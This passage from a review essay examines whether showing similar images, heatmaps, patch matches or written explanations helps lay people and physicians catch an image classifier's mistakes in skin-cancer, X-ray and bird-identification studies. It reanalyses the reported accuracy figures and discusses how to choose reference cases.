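Displays that improved people's accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. With only two possible answers, agreeing with the AI more often makes a person more accurate on the cases it gets right and less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. Similar images moved people 2.3 points further toward the AI than bare advice did when it was right, and 2.4 points further when it was wrong. A working check would have raised agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered agreement with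 its wrong ones. People seem to have treated the images as a second recommendation to accept the AI's label.

Similar images still led to higher accuracy than bare advice across all photographs, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With these effects, the images would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 51% of the time, but so would telling people to follow the AI more often.

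Chance could explain all of the differences between similar images and bare advice. The estimated advantage of similar images on all photographs is 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 5.0. A benefit of more than five points is therefore unlikely for this task and this way of choosing images, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. The extra loss of 2.4 points when the AI was wrong is even less certain, because each person saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong. If the groups were about equal in size, that loss represents about four answers.

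The clearest difference between displays was that the effect of written explanations depended significantly more on whether the AI was right than the effect of bare advice did (p = 0.035). Written explanations also led to a larger loss than bare advice when the AI was wrong, but that difference was not significant by itself.

One of the AI's errors shows how an explanation can mislead. The AI labeled an atypical mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can have it too. Images of the melanomas most similar to such a mole could mislead in the same way.

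Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the similar images, the GradCAM maps and the written explanations. When the AI was right, people gained no less from poor sets of similar images than from good ones, although the estimate is rough. If they had compared the photographs carefully, the poor sets should have helped them less. They gained about nine points more from poor written explanations than from poor sets of images, so they may have been somewhat less ready to accept poor images than poor text.

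Across the four displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, and the AI alone scored 83.3%. Nearly all of the improvement was on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore mostly helped people avoid false alarms, which is useful, but a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm.

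### The same displays with physicians

The second part used a harder task. Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each and asked them to type their three most likely diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up without treatment), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. The AI raised their accuracy by the following amounts, in percentage points.

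| Display | First diagnosis right | Any of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| GradCAM | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report on the published study, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. In the preprint, this is true of their first diagnoses, but the differences between displays were not significant, and GradCAM did best when all three diagnoses counted. For first diagnoses, clinicians did about five points worse with similar images than with bare advice. The confidence interval ran from 18 points worse to eight points better, which is consistent with either a large harm or a fairly large benefit.

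When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points with any display. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and contrast it with the losses among lay people. But the physicians started out right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who was already wrong and then adopted the AI's wrong answer would score the same. The lay participants started at about 70%, so the same tendency to follow the AI would have lowered their accuracy far more. As with the X-rays, we would need to know how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis to tell whether they resisted it.

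The physicians also made limited use of the AI when it was right. Averaged over the displays, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the AI. Even if all their correct answers were on photographs the AI got right, they would have put its correct diagnosis first in only about 42% of those cases. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, which suggests many of them listed the AI's answer second or third, below their own.

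In both experiments, physicians had the most to gain from help recognizing that the AI's label was right. When it was right, the X-ray physicians did five points better with label-matched images than with bare advice, but the primary care physicians gained about five points less with the images. Both differences could be due to chance.

If the difference between the two results is real, the choice of images might explain it. Four typical pneumothoraces remind a physician what to look for. The skin experiment used a fairly weak model to find the nearest neighbours. In testing, its accuracy on the four main diseases averaged only 48%, and the researchers reached 79% by selecting the photographs. A model that often confuses these diseases may also be poor at finding helpful comparisons. It also had few images of some diseases to choose from, since the collection of 108,585 photographs included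 only 248 of Lyme disease and 330 of the lymphoma.

### The effect of expertise

The lay people and the physicians did different tasks, so we can learn little about expertise by comparing them. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if those participants were right only on cases that the AI also got right. After adjusting for experience, age and other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points higher among participants who knew less about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

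This fits the idea that expertise protects people from an AI's errors, but the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A student who ignores the AI but misdiagnoses every case it got wrong still counts as deferential. In the task with moles and melanomas, a person guessing at random would have a one-in-four chance of misdiagnosing both cases the AI got wrong. People with less skill are therefore more likely to be classed as deferential whether or not they defer, which also weakens another of the study's findings, that deferential people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people).

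The lead author, quoted by Columbia DBMI, accounts for the difference by saying that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. If this is right, the novices who have the most to learn from reference cases are also the least able to judge whether a difference between two images matters. A lay person may see that a mole and three melanomas are all brown and uneven, and miss the feature a dermatologist would use to tell the mole from the melanomas.

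The X-ray experiment doesn't settle whether experts or novices benefit more. Solomon and colleagues emphasize the benefit to radiologists, who, when the AI was right, scored about 65% with the four cases, 60% with bare advice and 50% with saliency maps. But the 25 radiologists gave only about 50 such answers per mode, so the lead over bare advice is only two or three answers. When they divide the physicians by years in practice, Solomon and colleagues conclude that the cases were most useful to the less experienced, who scored about 70% when the AI was right, compared with 65% for the others, which is also a small difference.

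Experts can do better with explanations than with bare advice, despite the result for primary care physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

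An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes explanations of this kind as precise and specific to the field. It found that they made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than an AI without them did. Specialists may benefit from explanations that use the features they look for themselves, but this doesn't show that they would benefit from similar images.

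### Who answers first?

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of human and AI judgment. In the human-first version, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and answered again. In the AI-first version, they saw the photograph and the AI's output together, made a diagnosis, and then answered again with the output hidden so that both groups made two decisions.

Answering before seeing the AI made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first ended up 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who answered first ended up 2.0 points less accurate, but neither difference was close to significant. For a designer, the more natural comparison is between the first answers each group gave with the AI's output on the screen. In the preprint's statistical estimates, the accuracy of these answers differs by only 0.7 points for lay people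 and 0.2 points for physicians.

Seeing the AI first may still have made people more deferential. The share of deferential participants in the AI-first version was about 8 percentage points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who saw written explanations. With similar images, the increase after adjustment for other differences between participants was about 10 points for lay people and 9 for physicians. None of the four increases was significant after this adjustment.

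The evidence suggests that people may follow an AI more readily when they see its answer first, but it shows no overall loss of accuracy from seeing it first. Both can be true, because deferring more helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, as does Columbia DBMI when it presents the effect on physicians as established.

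Asking for the person's answer first also gives them something to compare with the AI's label when the reference cases appear, and it makes disagreement visible, so a system can respond to it. Zewe describes a version in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Reference cases for those conditions could help the user decide what to diagnose after rejecting the AI's answer, a problem that label-matched cases don't solve.

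### Should the public see similar images?

Xu and colleagues suggest that AI tools for the public might favor similar images over written explanations, because similar images encourage "active comparison rather than passive acceptance". They also write that such tools should put safety before persuasiveness.

The study's results only partly support the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17.0 points with similar images and 21.1 with written explanations, but the difference was not significant, and they lost even less with bare advice (14.6 points). The results also don't show that people actively compared the images, and if they did, it didn't help them reject wrong labels.

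Suppose 1,000 people each ask about a different photograph, and the AI is right as often as it was in the experiment. If the estimates are taken at face value, similar images would lead to about 19 more correct decisions than bare advice where the AI is right and four fewer where it is wrong, a net gain of 15. Written explanations would lead to 40 more and 11 fewer, respectively, a net gain of 29. A designer who cares only about average accuracy would therefore choose written explanations, and one who cares only about limiting the damage from AI errors would choose bare advice. Similar images rank between the two on both measures.

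A designer's choice among these displays should depend on which kind of error matters more. If an AI mistakes a mole for a melanoma and the user believes it, the user usually makes an unnecessary visit to a doctor, but if it mistakes a melanoma for a mole, the user may delay cancer treatment. The losses reported for each display combine the two errors, so they don't show which display is safest for someone who has a melanoma.

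Newer AI models haven't made such errors rare. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to choose among six diagnoses for each of 200 biopsy-proven skin lesions. Each got about 42% right. An image classifier based on a 2015 design and retrained on skin images got 62%. Both newer models called one melanoma a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged. The lesions were harder than average because each had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy, but people are also likely to ask an AI about moles that worry them.

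How much people can gain by deferring to an AI also depends on their own skill. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports a study in which a recent AI model diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than less experienced clinicians but less accurately than experts. A display that only increases agreement with such a model would tend to help less experienced clinicians and could hurt experts.

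Xu and colleagues propose showing clinicians similar cases or conflicting features only when their first diagnosis differs from the AI's, and giving a brief reason in routine cases. This would save time and focus the comparison on cases where at least one of them must be wrong. It would not help with errors that the clinician and the AI share, and neither experiment tested the proposal.

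## Can examples help untrained people catch an image classifier's mistakes?

The lay participants in the skin-cancer experiment saw too few wrong labels to show much about how people catch errors. In a 2022 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed each participant about 15 wrong labels on photographs of everyday objects or birds. They tested plain nearest neighbours and neighbours with boxes drawn around the matching details.

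The boxes led people to reject more of the AI's wrong bird labels, but also more of its right ones. Because half the labels in the test were wrong, the boxes appeared to help overall. At the classifiers' actual error rates, people would have judged more labels correctly with the neighbours without boxes. Newer models are more accurate than these classifiers, which increases the boxes' disadvantage.

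### From similar images to matched patches

The classifiers all use ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images. The simplest of those that show examples is called kNN, for "k nearest neighbours". It labels a photograph in four steps:

1. ResNet-50 turns the photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. The classifier compares this list with the list for every training image, using the angle between the two lists as the measure of similarity.
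3. The 20 most similar images vote. The most common label among them becomes the answer, and its share of the 20 votes becomes the confidence score.
4. The screen shows the five most similar images that voted for the answer, or fewer if it got fewer than five votes.

These examples are the nearest neighbours that share the predicted label, and kNN used them to produce its answer. But wrong answers also come with similar-looking examples, because kNN makes a mistake only when images from the wrong class are among the most similar. For example, it labeled an ibex against a cloudy blue sky as a parachute because many parachute photographs have the same background.

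Two other classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, compare details to avoid such mistakes. Both start with the 50 images that kNN ranks as most similar and divide each image into a grid of 49 patches. They re-rank the 50 images by how well each one's patches match the photograph's, and then a vote among the top 20 decides the label, as before.

EMD-Corr uses the "earth mover's distance", which is the cheapest way to turn one set of piles of earth into another. Each patch is a pile, and more important patches are bigger. The algorithm chooses how much to move from each patch i of the photograph to each patch j of the stored image, written f(i,j), so as to minimize the total cost

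Σ d(i,j) × f(i,j)

where d(i,j) is how different the two patches are. It keeps the five pairs with the largest flows and adds up their costs to get the distance between the images.

CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. A separate network first matches each patch of the photograph to the corresponding place in the stored image, such as one bird's beak to the other's. The classifier then discards the unimportant patches and scores the stored image by the five most similar pairs that remain.

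Both classifiers show five images with the predicted label and draw boxes around the five matched pairs in each. CHM-Corr labeled the ibex correctly because it matched mostly the animal and ignored the sky. But the matching is slow. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, CHM-Corr's re-ranking took about 11 seconds per photograph, while a fast version of kNN took about 0.02 seconds. The matching also didn't make the classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs. On the bird collection, which has 200 species, ResNet-50 alone was right 85.8% of the time, kNN 85.5%, EMD-Corr 85.0% and CHM-Corr 83.3%.

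### What people did with the matches

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people online and kept results from 354 for ImageNet and 355 for the birds. Each person looked at 30 photographs and answered yes or no to whether ResNet-50's label was right, so the results measure how accurately people detect its errors. One group saw only the label and confidence score, and the others also saw similar images, with or without boxes. About 60 people used each display in each study.

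Just before each photograph, every participant saw training images of the class the AI had predicted (three for ImageNet, with a one-sentence definition, and six for the birds). This changes what the results mean, because even the group that saw only a label and a confidence score had just looked at examples, such as six red-faced cormorants before judging the label "red-faced cormorant".

Everyone in this experiment could compare the photograph with generic examples from memory, so the experiment measures what nearest neighbours and patch matches add to that comparison, not what they add to advice alone. Fok and Weld's conclusion that the neighbours didn't enable verification has the same limit.

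The table shows the percentage of right labels that people accepted, the percentage of wrong labels that they rejected, and their accuracy overall.

| Display | Objects: right accepted | Objects: wrong rejected | Objects: overall | Birds: right accepted | Birds: wrong rejected | Birds: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 92 | 71 | 81.6 | 90 | 41 | 65.5 |
| kNN images | 95 | 56 | 75.8 | 96 | 33 | 64.8 |
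| EMD-Corr images, boxes hidden | 95 | 60 | 77.7 | 93 | 35 | 64.1 |
| EMD-Corr images with boxes | 94 | 64 | 78.9 | 85 | 50 | 67.6 |
| CHM-Corr images, boxes hidden | 97 | 59 | 77.6 | 93 | 39 | 65.7 |
| CHM-Corr images with boxes | 95 | 60 | 77.2 | 86 | 53 | 69.7 |

(Most of the split figures are derived from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Because half the labels were right, the percentage of right labels accepted equals accuracy plus the acceptance rate minus 50.)

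On birds, people did significantly better overall with either display that had boxes than with any display that didn't. On objects, the group that saw only a label and a confidence score did best and rejected more of the wrong labels than any other group. The paper's claim that patch matches help people reject errors more accurately than any other method therefore holds only for birds.

Comparisons between classifiers are hard to interpret because each group judged a different classifier's answers on a different set of photographs. ResNet-50's mistakes on everyday objects may have been easier to spot. The most reliable comparison is between the same classifier's images with and without boxes. On birds, people who saw the boxes rejected 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels for both classifiers, but they also accepted fewer of the right labels, by eight points for EMD-Corr and seven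 for CHM-Corr. On objects, the boxes made no significant difference.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the boxes made people reject more of the AI's answers. Images chosen by comparing patches vary more than those chosen by kNN, so they are more likely to include one that looks unlike the photograph. Some boxes also fall on the background, which may make people doubt the AI. A box on the background would be a poor reason to reject an answer, since the AI can match a patch of sky and still name the right bird.

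Many of the errors would have been hard to catch with any display. The mistake that fooled kNN users most often was calling a California gull a western gull, which they accepted 21 times. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, a later paper from the same team, tried taking the examples from several candidate classes instead. (They write that people accepted wrong bird labels at a rate of 81.5% with kNN images, but that is the rate for all labels. For wrong labels it was 67%.)

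### How the share of wrong labels changes the ranking

If half the labels are wrong, becoming more suspicious improves people's scores as long as their rejection rate rises more for wrong labels than for right ones. In ordinary use, the bird classifiers would give five or six right labels for every wrong one, so rejecting right labels would lower people's scores much more.

The next table recalculates the bird results at each classifier's real accuracy. These figures aren't in the paper, and they hold only if people would accept and reject the classifier's answers at the same rates when errors are rarer. In practice, people might become more trusting.

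| Display | Half the labels wrong | Real error rate | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| kNN images | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| EMD-Corr images, boxes hidden | 64.1% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| EMD-Corr images with boxes | 67.6% | 79.7% | 85.0% |
| CHM-Corr images, boxes hidden | 65.7% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| CHM-Corr images with boxes | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

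The two displays that did best in the experiment now do worst, and people who saw them would have judged more labels correctly by accepting every label. The kNN images go from second-worst to best because people who saw them rarely rejected a correct label.

Suppose an AI labels 1,000 birds and gets 850 right. People who see CHM-Corr's boxes would catch about 30 more errors than people who see kNN images, but would also reject about 87 more correct labels. This could still be worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label, for instance if a rejection only means that an expert takes a second look. People using CHM-Corr would be more accurate overall only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

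The boxes may have made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones, or just more inclined to reject labels. A standard measure from signal detection theory, d′, distinguishes these effects. It converts the share of right labels accepted and the share of wrong labels rejected into positions on a bell curve and adds them. A person who can't tell right labels from wrong ones scores zero, no matter how often they reject labels.

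By this measure, the boxes didn't help on birds. With EMD-Corr's images, d′ was 1.09 without boxes and 1.04 with them. With CHM-Corr's images, it was 1.17 with or without them. The kNN group scored highest, at 1.35, and the group shown only a label and confidence scored 1.05. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the boxes mainly made people more suspicious, though differences between the photographs could explain kNN's lead.

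More accurate classifiers make it harder for such checks to improve decisions. Several papers describe better bird classifiers, and the one in *Beyond Frequency* (2025) is 92.7% accurate on the same collection. If people judged that classifier's labels as they judged kNN's, they would be right 91.7% of the time, less often than if they accepted every label. Object classifiers have improved too. On the corrected ImageNet labels used in the experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83.0%, while *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 88.7% for DINOv3-B, a recent model.

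### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

Nguyen and colleagues also claim to be the first to show complementary performance in image classification. Their method keeps the AI's label when its confidence is above a threshold and has a person judge the remaining images. They calculated the result from judgments they had already collected, rather than running a separate experiment.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the confidence threshold was 45%. The AI's confidence was above it on 88.5% of photographs, and 89.2% of those labels were right. People judged the remaining labels with 84.6% accuracy, which brought overall accuracy to 88.6%. Without people, accepting the labels above the threshold and automatically rejecting the others was 86.1% accurate. Averaged over the four classifiers, adding people raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on objects and 0.02 percentage points on birds.

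This is weak evidence for reference cases because team accuracy on both collections was highest with ResNet-50, whose users saw no similar images beyond the generic ones. It also doesn't establish complementary performance in the usual sense, because the "human-only" score comes from people who saw the AI's label and confidence. Nobody measured their accuracy without that information.

The paper also uses different error rates when it compares people with the AI and the team. Its 81.6% accuracy for people who judge every ResNet-50 label on objects comes from a test in which half the labels were wrong, while the figures for the AI and the team use real error rates. At the real error rate, people who judge every label would score about 88.5%, practically the same as the team. The same calculation gives 88.3% to 88.5% for the other three classifiers, slightly higher than their teams' scores.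 Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about saved a lot of work, but it didn't make the decisions more accurate than having people judge every label.

The low-confidence cases have a similar problem, though it probably matters less. Of the 455 judgments below ResNet-50's threshold on objects, 408 were about wrong labels, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 90%. In ordinary use, about 37% of the labels in that range would be right. But people would only need to accept about one in eight of those right labels for the team to beat the AI working alone. They accepted 92% of right labels overall, so the team's advantage over the AI on objects probably holds.

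### When neighbours expose an error

An earlier experiment by the same team gives a cleaner test of nearest neighbours, because every group judged labels from the same classifier on the same pool of photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested 320 lay people on ImageNet objects or 120 dog breeds. As in the later experiment, everyone first saw three generic images of the predicted class. Everyone also saw the AI's label and confidence. Some were shown the three nearest neighbours with the predicted label as well, and others were shown one of three kinds of heatmap, including GradCAM.

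The table covers unaltered photographs. The test contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, so the "realistic mix" columns weight the results by how often each difficulty level occurs in the full collection.

| Display | Objects: right accepted | Objects: wrong rejected | Objects: realistic mix | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected | Dogs: realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
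| Label and confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 84.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% | 76.5% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 88.8% | 77.9% | 39.5% | 79.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 82.9% |

For images of objects, people who saw neighbours accepted more right labels and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the label and confidence. A working check should do both, although the gain on wrong labels is small enough to be due to chance. Neighbours helped most with the AI's low-confidence errors, of which people rejected 89% with neighbours and 79% without. In one example, the AI called a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the neighbours showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph didn't have.

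When people checked labels on dog photographs, neighbours made them more likely to accept the AI's label, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI called an Eskimo dog a malamute, the malamutes shown as neighbours looked much like the dog in the photograph, and most lay people don't know what distinguishes the two breeds. Neighbours seem to help people catch an error when the two classes look different to them, but that is also when people need the least help.

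The dog results also depended on the mix of photographs. On the test's own mix, people who saw neighbours were slightly less accurate than people who saw only the label and confidence (56.7% against 58.3%). On the realistic mix, they were 6.4 points more accurate than that group, and also more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 81.1%. They improved by accepting more correct labels, but they still missed two thirds of the errors in the test.

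The 2021 experiment also included adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes designed to make a classifier fail. People who saw neighbours caught about four percentage points more of these errors on objects, but fewer on dogs. Across the full set of images, two thirds of the labels were wrong. On the objects in this set, people were right 76.1% of the time with neighbours and 72.6% with GradCAM, a significant difference. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with neighbours (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%).

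### Do people see the resemblance that the AI sees?

Patch matches can only help if the matched patches look alike to the person. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two bird classifiers that compare a photograph with prototypes, which are small pieces of training images that the model treats as typical of a class. ProtoPNet adds up how well the photograph matches ten prototypes for each species. ProtoTree follows a branching series of yes-or-no checks, each for one prototype, until it reaches a species.

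About 50 people took part in each test. In one task, people said whether they believed a single prediction. They believed 54% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 63% of ProtoTree's. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. The species' names were hidden so that people had to rely on the images. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People did better with GradCAM's heatmaps, at 71.2%, but Kim and colleagues built a different interface for each method, so this isn't a strict ranking.

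People also rated how similar the matched patches were. Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. A user may therefore see no resemblance in a match that counts strongly toward the AI's answer, and could reject a correct label because of it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by class, which many of the models don't do. These are fair criticisms of the similarity ratings, but they apply less to the finding that people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, because that finding didn't depend on fine ratings.

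Giving users control over the patches doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which parts of a bird image CHM-Corr should compare and then see whether its label changed. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, rejected 59% of wrong labels with this tool and 60% with the ordinary display. They apparently took a stable label as a sign that it was right. When a wrong label stayed the same after their changes, they rejected it 53% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% when it changed.

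Better-chosen neighbours may help more. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen using particular features, in a domain that participants didn't know. Unlike the boxes on the bird photographs, the feature-guided neighbours made people more doubtful of wrong labels (an average correctness rating of 2.49, against 2.83 with ordinary neighbours) without making them noticeably more doubtful of right ones (4.33 against 4.35). People also decided about three seconds faster with the feature-guided neighbours.

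## Which cases should be shown?

A designer can choose the cases in four main ways, and one mistake by a bird classifier shows how much they differ. In the paper that introduced PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues describe a photograph of a lazuli bunting that ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting. The classifier gave indigo bunting 57% confidence, blue grosbeak 24%, and lazuli bunting 16%.

Suppose the bird is an adult male with a blue head, an orange breast and a white belly. The four choices would produce displays roughly like these, though nobody has tested all four on this photograph.

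| Cases chosen | What the user would see | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples of the predicted label | Several adult male indigo buntings, blue all over | The orange breast stands out as a mismatch |
| Nearest neighbours within the predicted label | The indigo buntings most like the photograph, such as young males with patchy blue and brown feathers | The mismatch is easier to miss |
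| Nearest case from each possible label, AI's answer hidden | 200 birds, one per species | The right species is there, but hard to find |
| Nearest case from each of the five most probable labels | An indigo bunting, a blue grosbeak, a lazuli bunting, a Florida jay and a Tennessee warbler | The user can see that another species fits better |

If an AI mislabels a lazuli bunting as an indigo bunting, a person who sees only indigo buntings for comparison can learn at most that the label is wrong. Adding a lazuli bunting to the display can also show them the right answer, so it could raise fallback accuracy as well as error detection.

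### Typical examples of the predicted label

An expert can pick typical examples by hand, like the four canonical films in the chest X-ray experiment. When the AI was right, physicians did slightly better with these films than with the AI's advice alone, but they did no better when it was wrong.

A computer can also pick them. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes a method for doing so and tests it on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that the participants didn't know. The method has six steps:

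1. For each training image, find the patches that most influence the classifier, using LIME, a technique that alters parts of an image and records how the answer changes.
2. For each digit, combine these patches across 1,000 images and keep those that recur in about the same place.
3. Discard patches that make little difference to the classifier's confidence across the digit as a whole.
4. Sort the remaining patches into seven clusters by shape, keep the most important patch from each, and drop near-duplicates.
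5. Build a prototype of the digit by taking the median value of each pixel across all its training images.
6. Score the training images that carry the predicted label by how far they depart from the prototype inside the chosen patches, and show the three with the lowest scores.

The score for a candidate image N is

L(N) = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where P is the prototype and Mᵢ is a mask that keeps the pixels inside patch i and sets the rest to zero. The image under decision doesn't appear in the formula. If the system scores every image with the predicted label, as the paper's main description has it, then all images that get the same label also get the same three examples. (Another passage suggests that the system first makes a shortlist of similar images, in which case the examples would vary.)

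The paper compares these examples with ordinary nearest neighbours that also carry the predicted label. The feature-guided examples were closer to the prototype on average (a distance of 4.14, against 5.55), as expected, because the method selects for this. They were also further on average from the image under decision (6.87, against 4.92), which confirms that the method gives up some resemblance to the image in exchange.

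In the user study, 98 people judged 36 digits, half of which the classifier had misread. They saw three examples with each digit, either feature-guided or ordinary neighbours. With the feature-guided examples, people judged the classifier's answer correctly 70% of the time and incorrectly 17% of the time, compared with 65% and 21% for ordinary neighbours. (The rest were presumably undecided, since people answered on a five-point scale.)

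This is a modest gain, but people became more doubtful of wrong labels while rating right ones about the same. The benefit should therefore remain when the AI makes fewer mistakes, unlike the benefit of the boxes on bird photographs. People didn't rate the feature-guided examples as more helpful or trust the system more, so a designer who only asked users which display was more helpful would have missed the difference.

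The study had no group that received advice without examples, so it shows that typical examples beat lookalikes on this task, but not that they beat showing no examples. The method may also be hard to use on other tasks. Each digit is centred in a clean image, so the median of many 4s still looks like a 4, but the median of many bird photographs would be a blur.

Typical examples can also lead people to reject a correct label when the case is unusual. Female indigo buntings are brown, so a row of blue males would make a correctly labelled female look like an error. A more varied set would help. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) found that people choosing examples of a category tend to pick a set that represents the whole category, and that a rule based on representativeness predicts their choices better than one based only on variety. This finding doesn't show which examples help people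 catch errors.

### Nearest neighbours within the predicted label

Nearest neighbours work better for unusual cases. If the photograph shows a brown female indigo bunting, the system can find other brown females, and the user has less reason to reject the right label. But the system also retrieves the closest lookalikes when the label is wrong, so a match is weaker evidence that the label is right. In the PCNN study, people who saw the five nearest images from the predicted species accepted 78% of the wrong labels.

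The nearest case by a computer's measure may also not be the one a person would pick. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the system matched them by color when it matched them by shape. If the archive has few cases of the right kind, even the nearest one may be a poor match.

Most systems measure similarity with the features a classifier has learned, but these can work poorly for comparing individual images. ResNet-50, an image classifier, identified the correct bird species in 85.8% of photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same network's features to re-rank its ten most probable species by how similar each one's nearest image was to the photograph, accuracy fell to 60.2%.

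These features often fail to match human judgements too. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) found that unmodified vision models matched human similarity judgements poorly on almost every dataset tested. After fine-tuning on human-like judgements, different kinds of model matched people's judgements about equally well.

Part of the difficulty is that people's judgments of similarity don't behave like distances. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews psychological research showing that these judgments are asymmetric, so people can find A more like B than B is like A, and that they depend on context. That context includes the other images on the screen. A user who sees only indigo buntings may notice that the bird in the photograph is also blue, while a lazuli bunting next to them would draw attention to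 the color of the breast.

### Training a model on human similarity

Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how classifiers learn. Classifiers are trained to separate labels, so they can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people find counterintuitive or can't see. Two images may therefore be close together in the model's representation but look quite different to a person.

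A model trained only on human similarity judgements would avoid this problem, but it couldn't classify, and the cases it chose would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model both to classify and to match human similarity judgements. They showed crowdworkers a reference image and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more similar to the reference. They collected 4,000 judgements for photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia.

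The model learns by minimizing

λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (similarity loss)

For each human judgement, the similarity loss is

max( d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0 )

Here d is the distance between two images in the model's representation, r is the reference, p is the candidate the person picked, and n is the other candidate. The loss is zero when p is closer to r than n is by at least 1. Otherwise, training pulls p toward r and pushes n away. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight.

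People sometimes picked a candidate with the wrong label, such as a moth that looked like the reference butterfly. In one version of the method, Liu and colleagues discarded these judgements (16% of the total for butterflies and moths, and 21% for X-rays). It is therefore unclear whether the remaining judgements taught the model about human perception or just gave it more information about the labels.

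One test used a simulated user who had to classify drawings of two imaginary insects. The simulated user was right 89.7% of the time when an ordinary classifier chose the cases. Extra training on comparisons derived only from the labels lowered this to 72.3%. Using the simulated user's own comparisons between images with the same label instead raised it to 96.0%. Those comparisons contain no information about the labels, so the benefit in this simulation came from learning how the user perceived the images.

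### The nearest case from each label, with the AI's answer hidden

Liu and colleagues then tested the model with real people, mainly as neutral decision support. When there are only two labels and no prediction is shown, the person can choose the label of the case that looks more similar. Liu and colleagues prefer neutral support to justifying a visible prediction because it leaves the decision to the person.

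The table shows how often crowdworkers without medical training chose the right label. The last row is the accuracy of a classifier trained only on labels.

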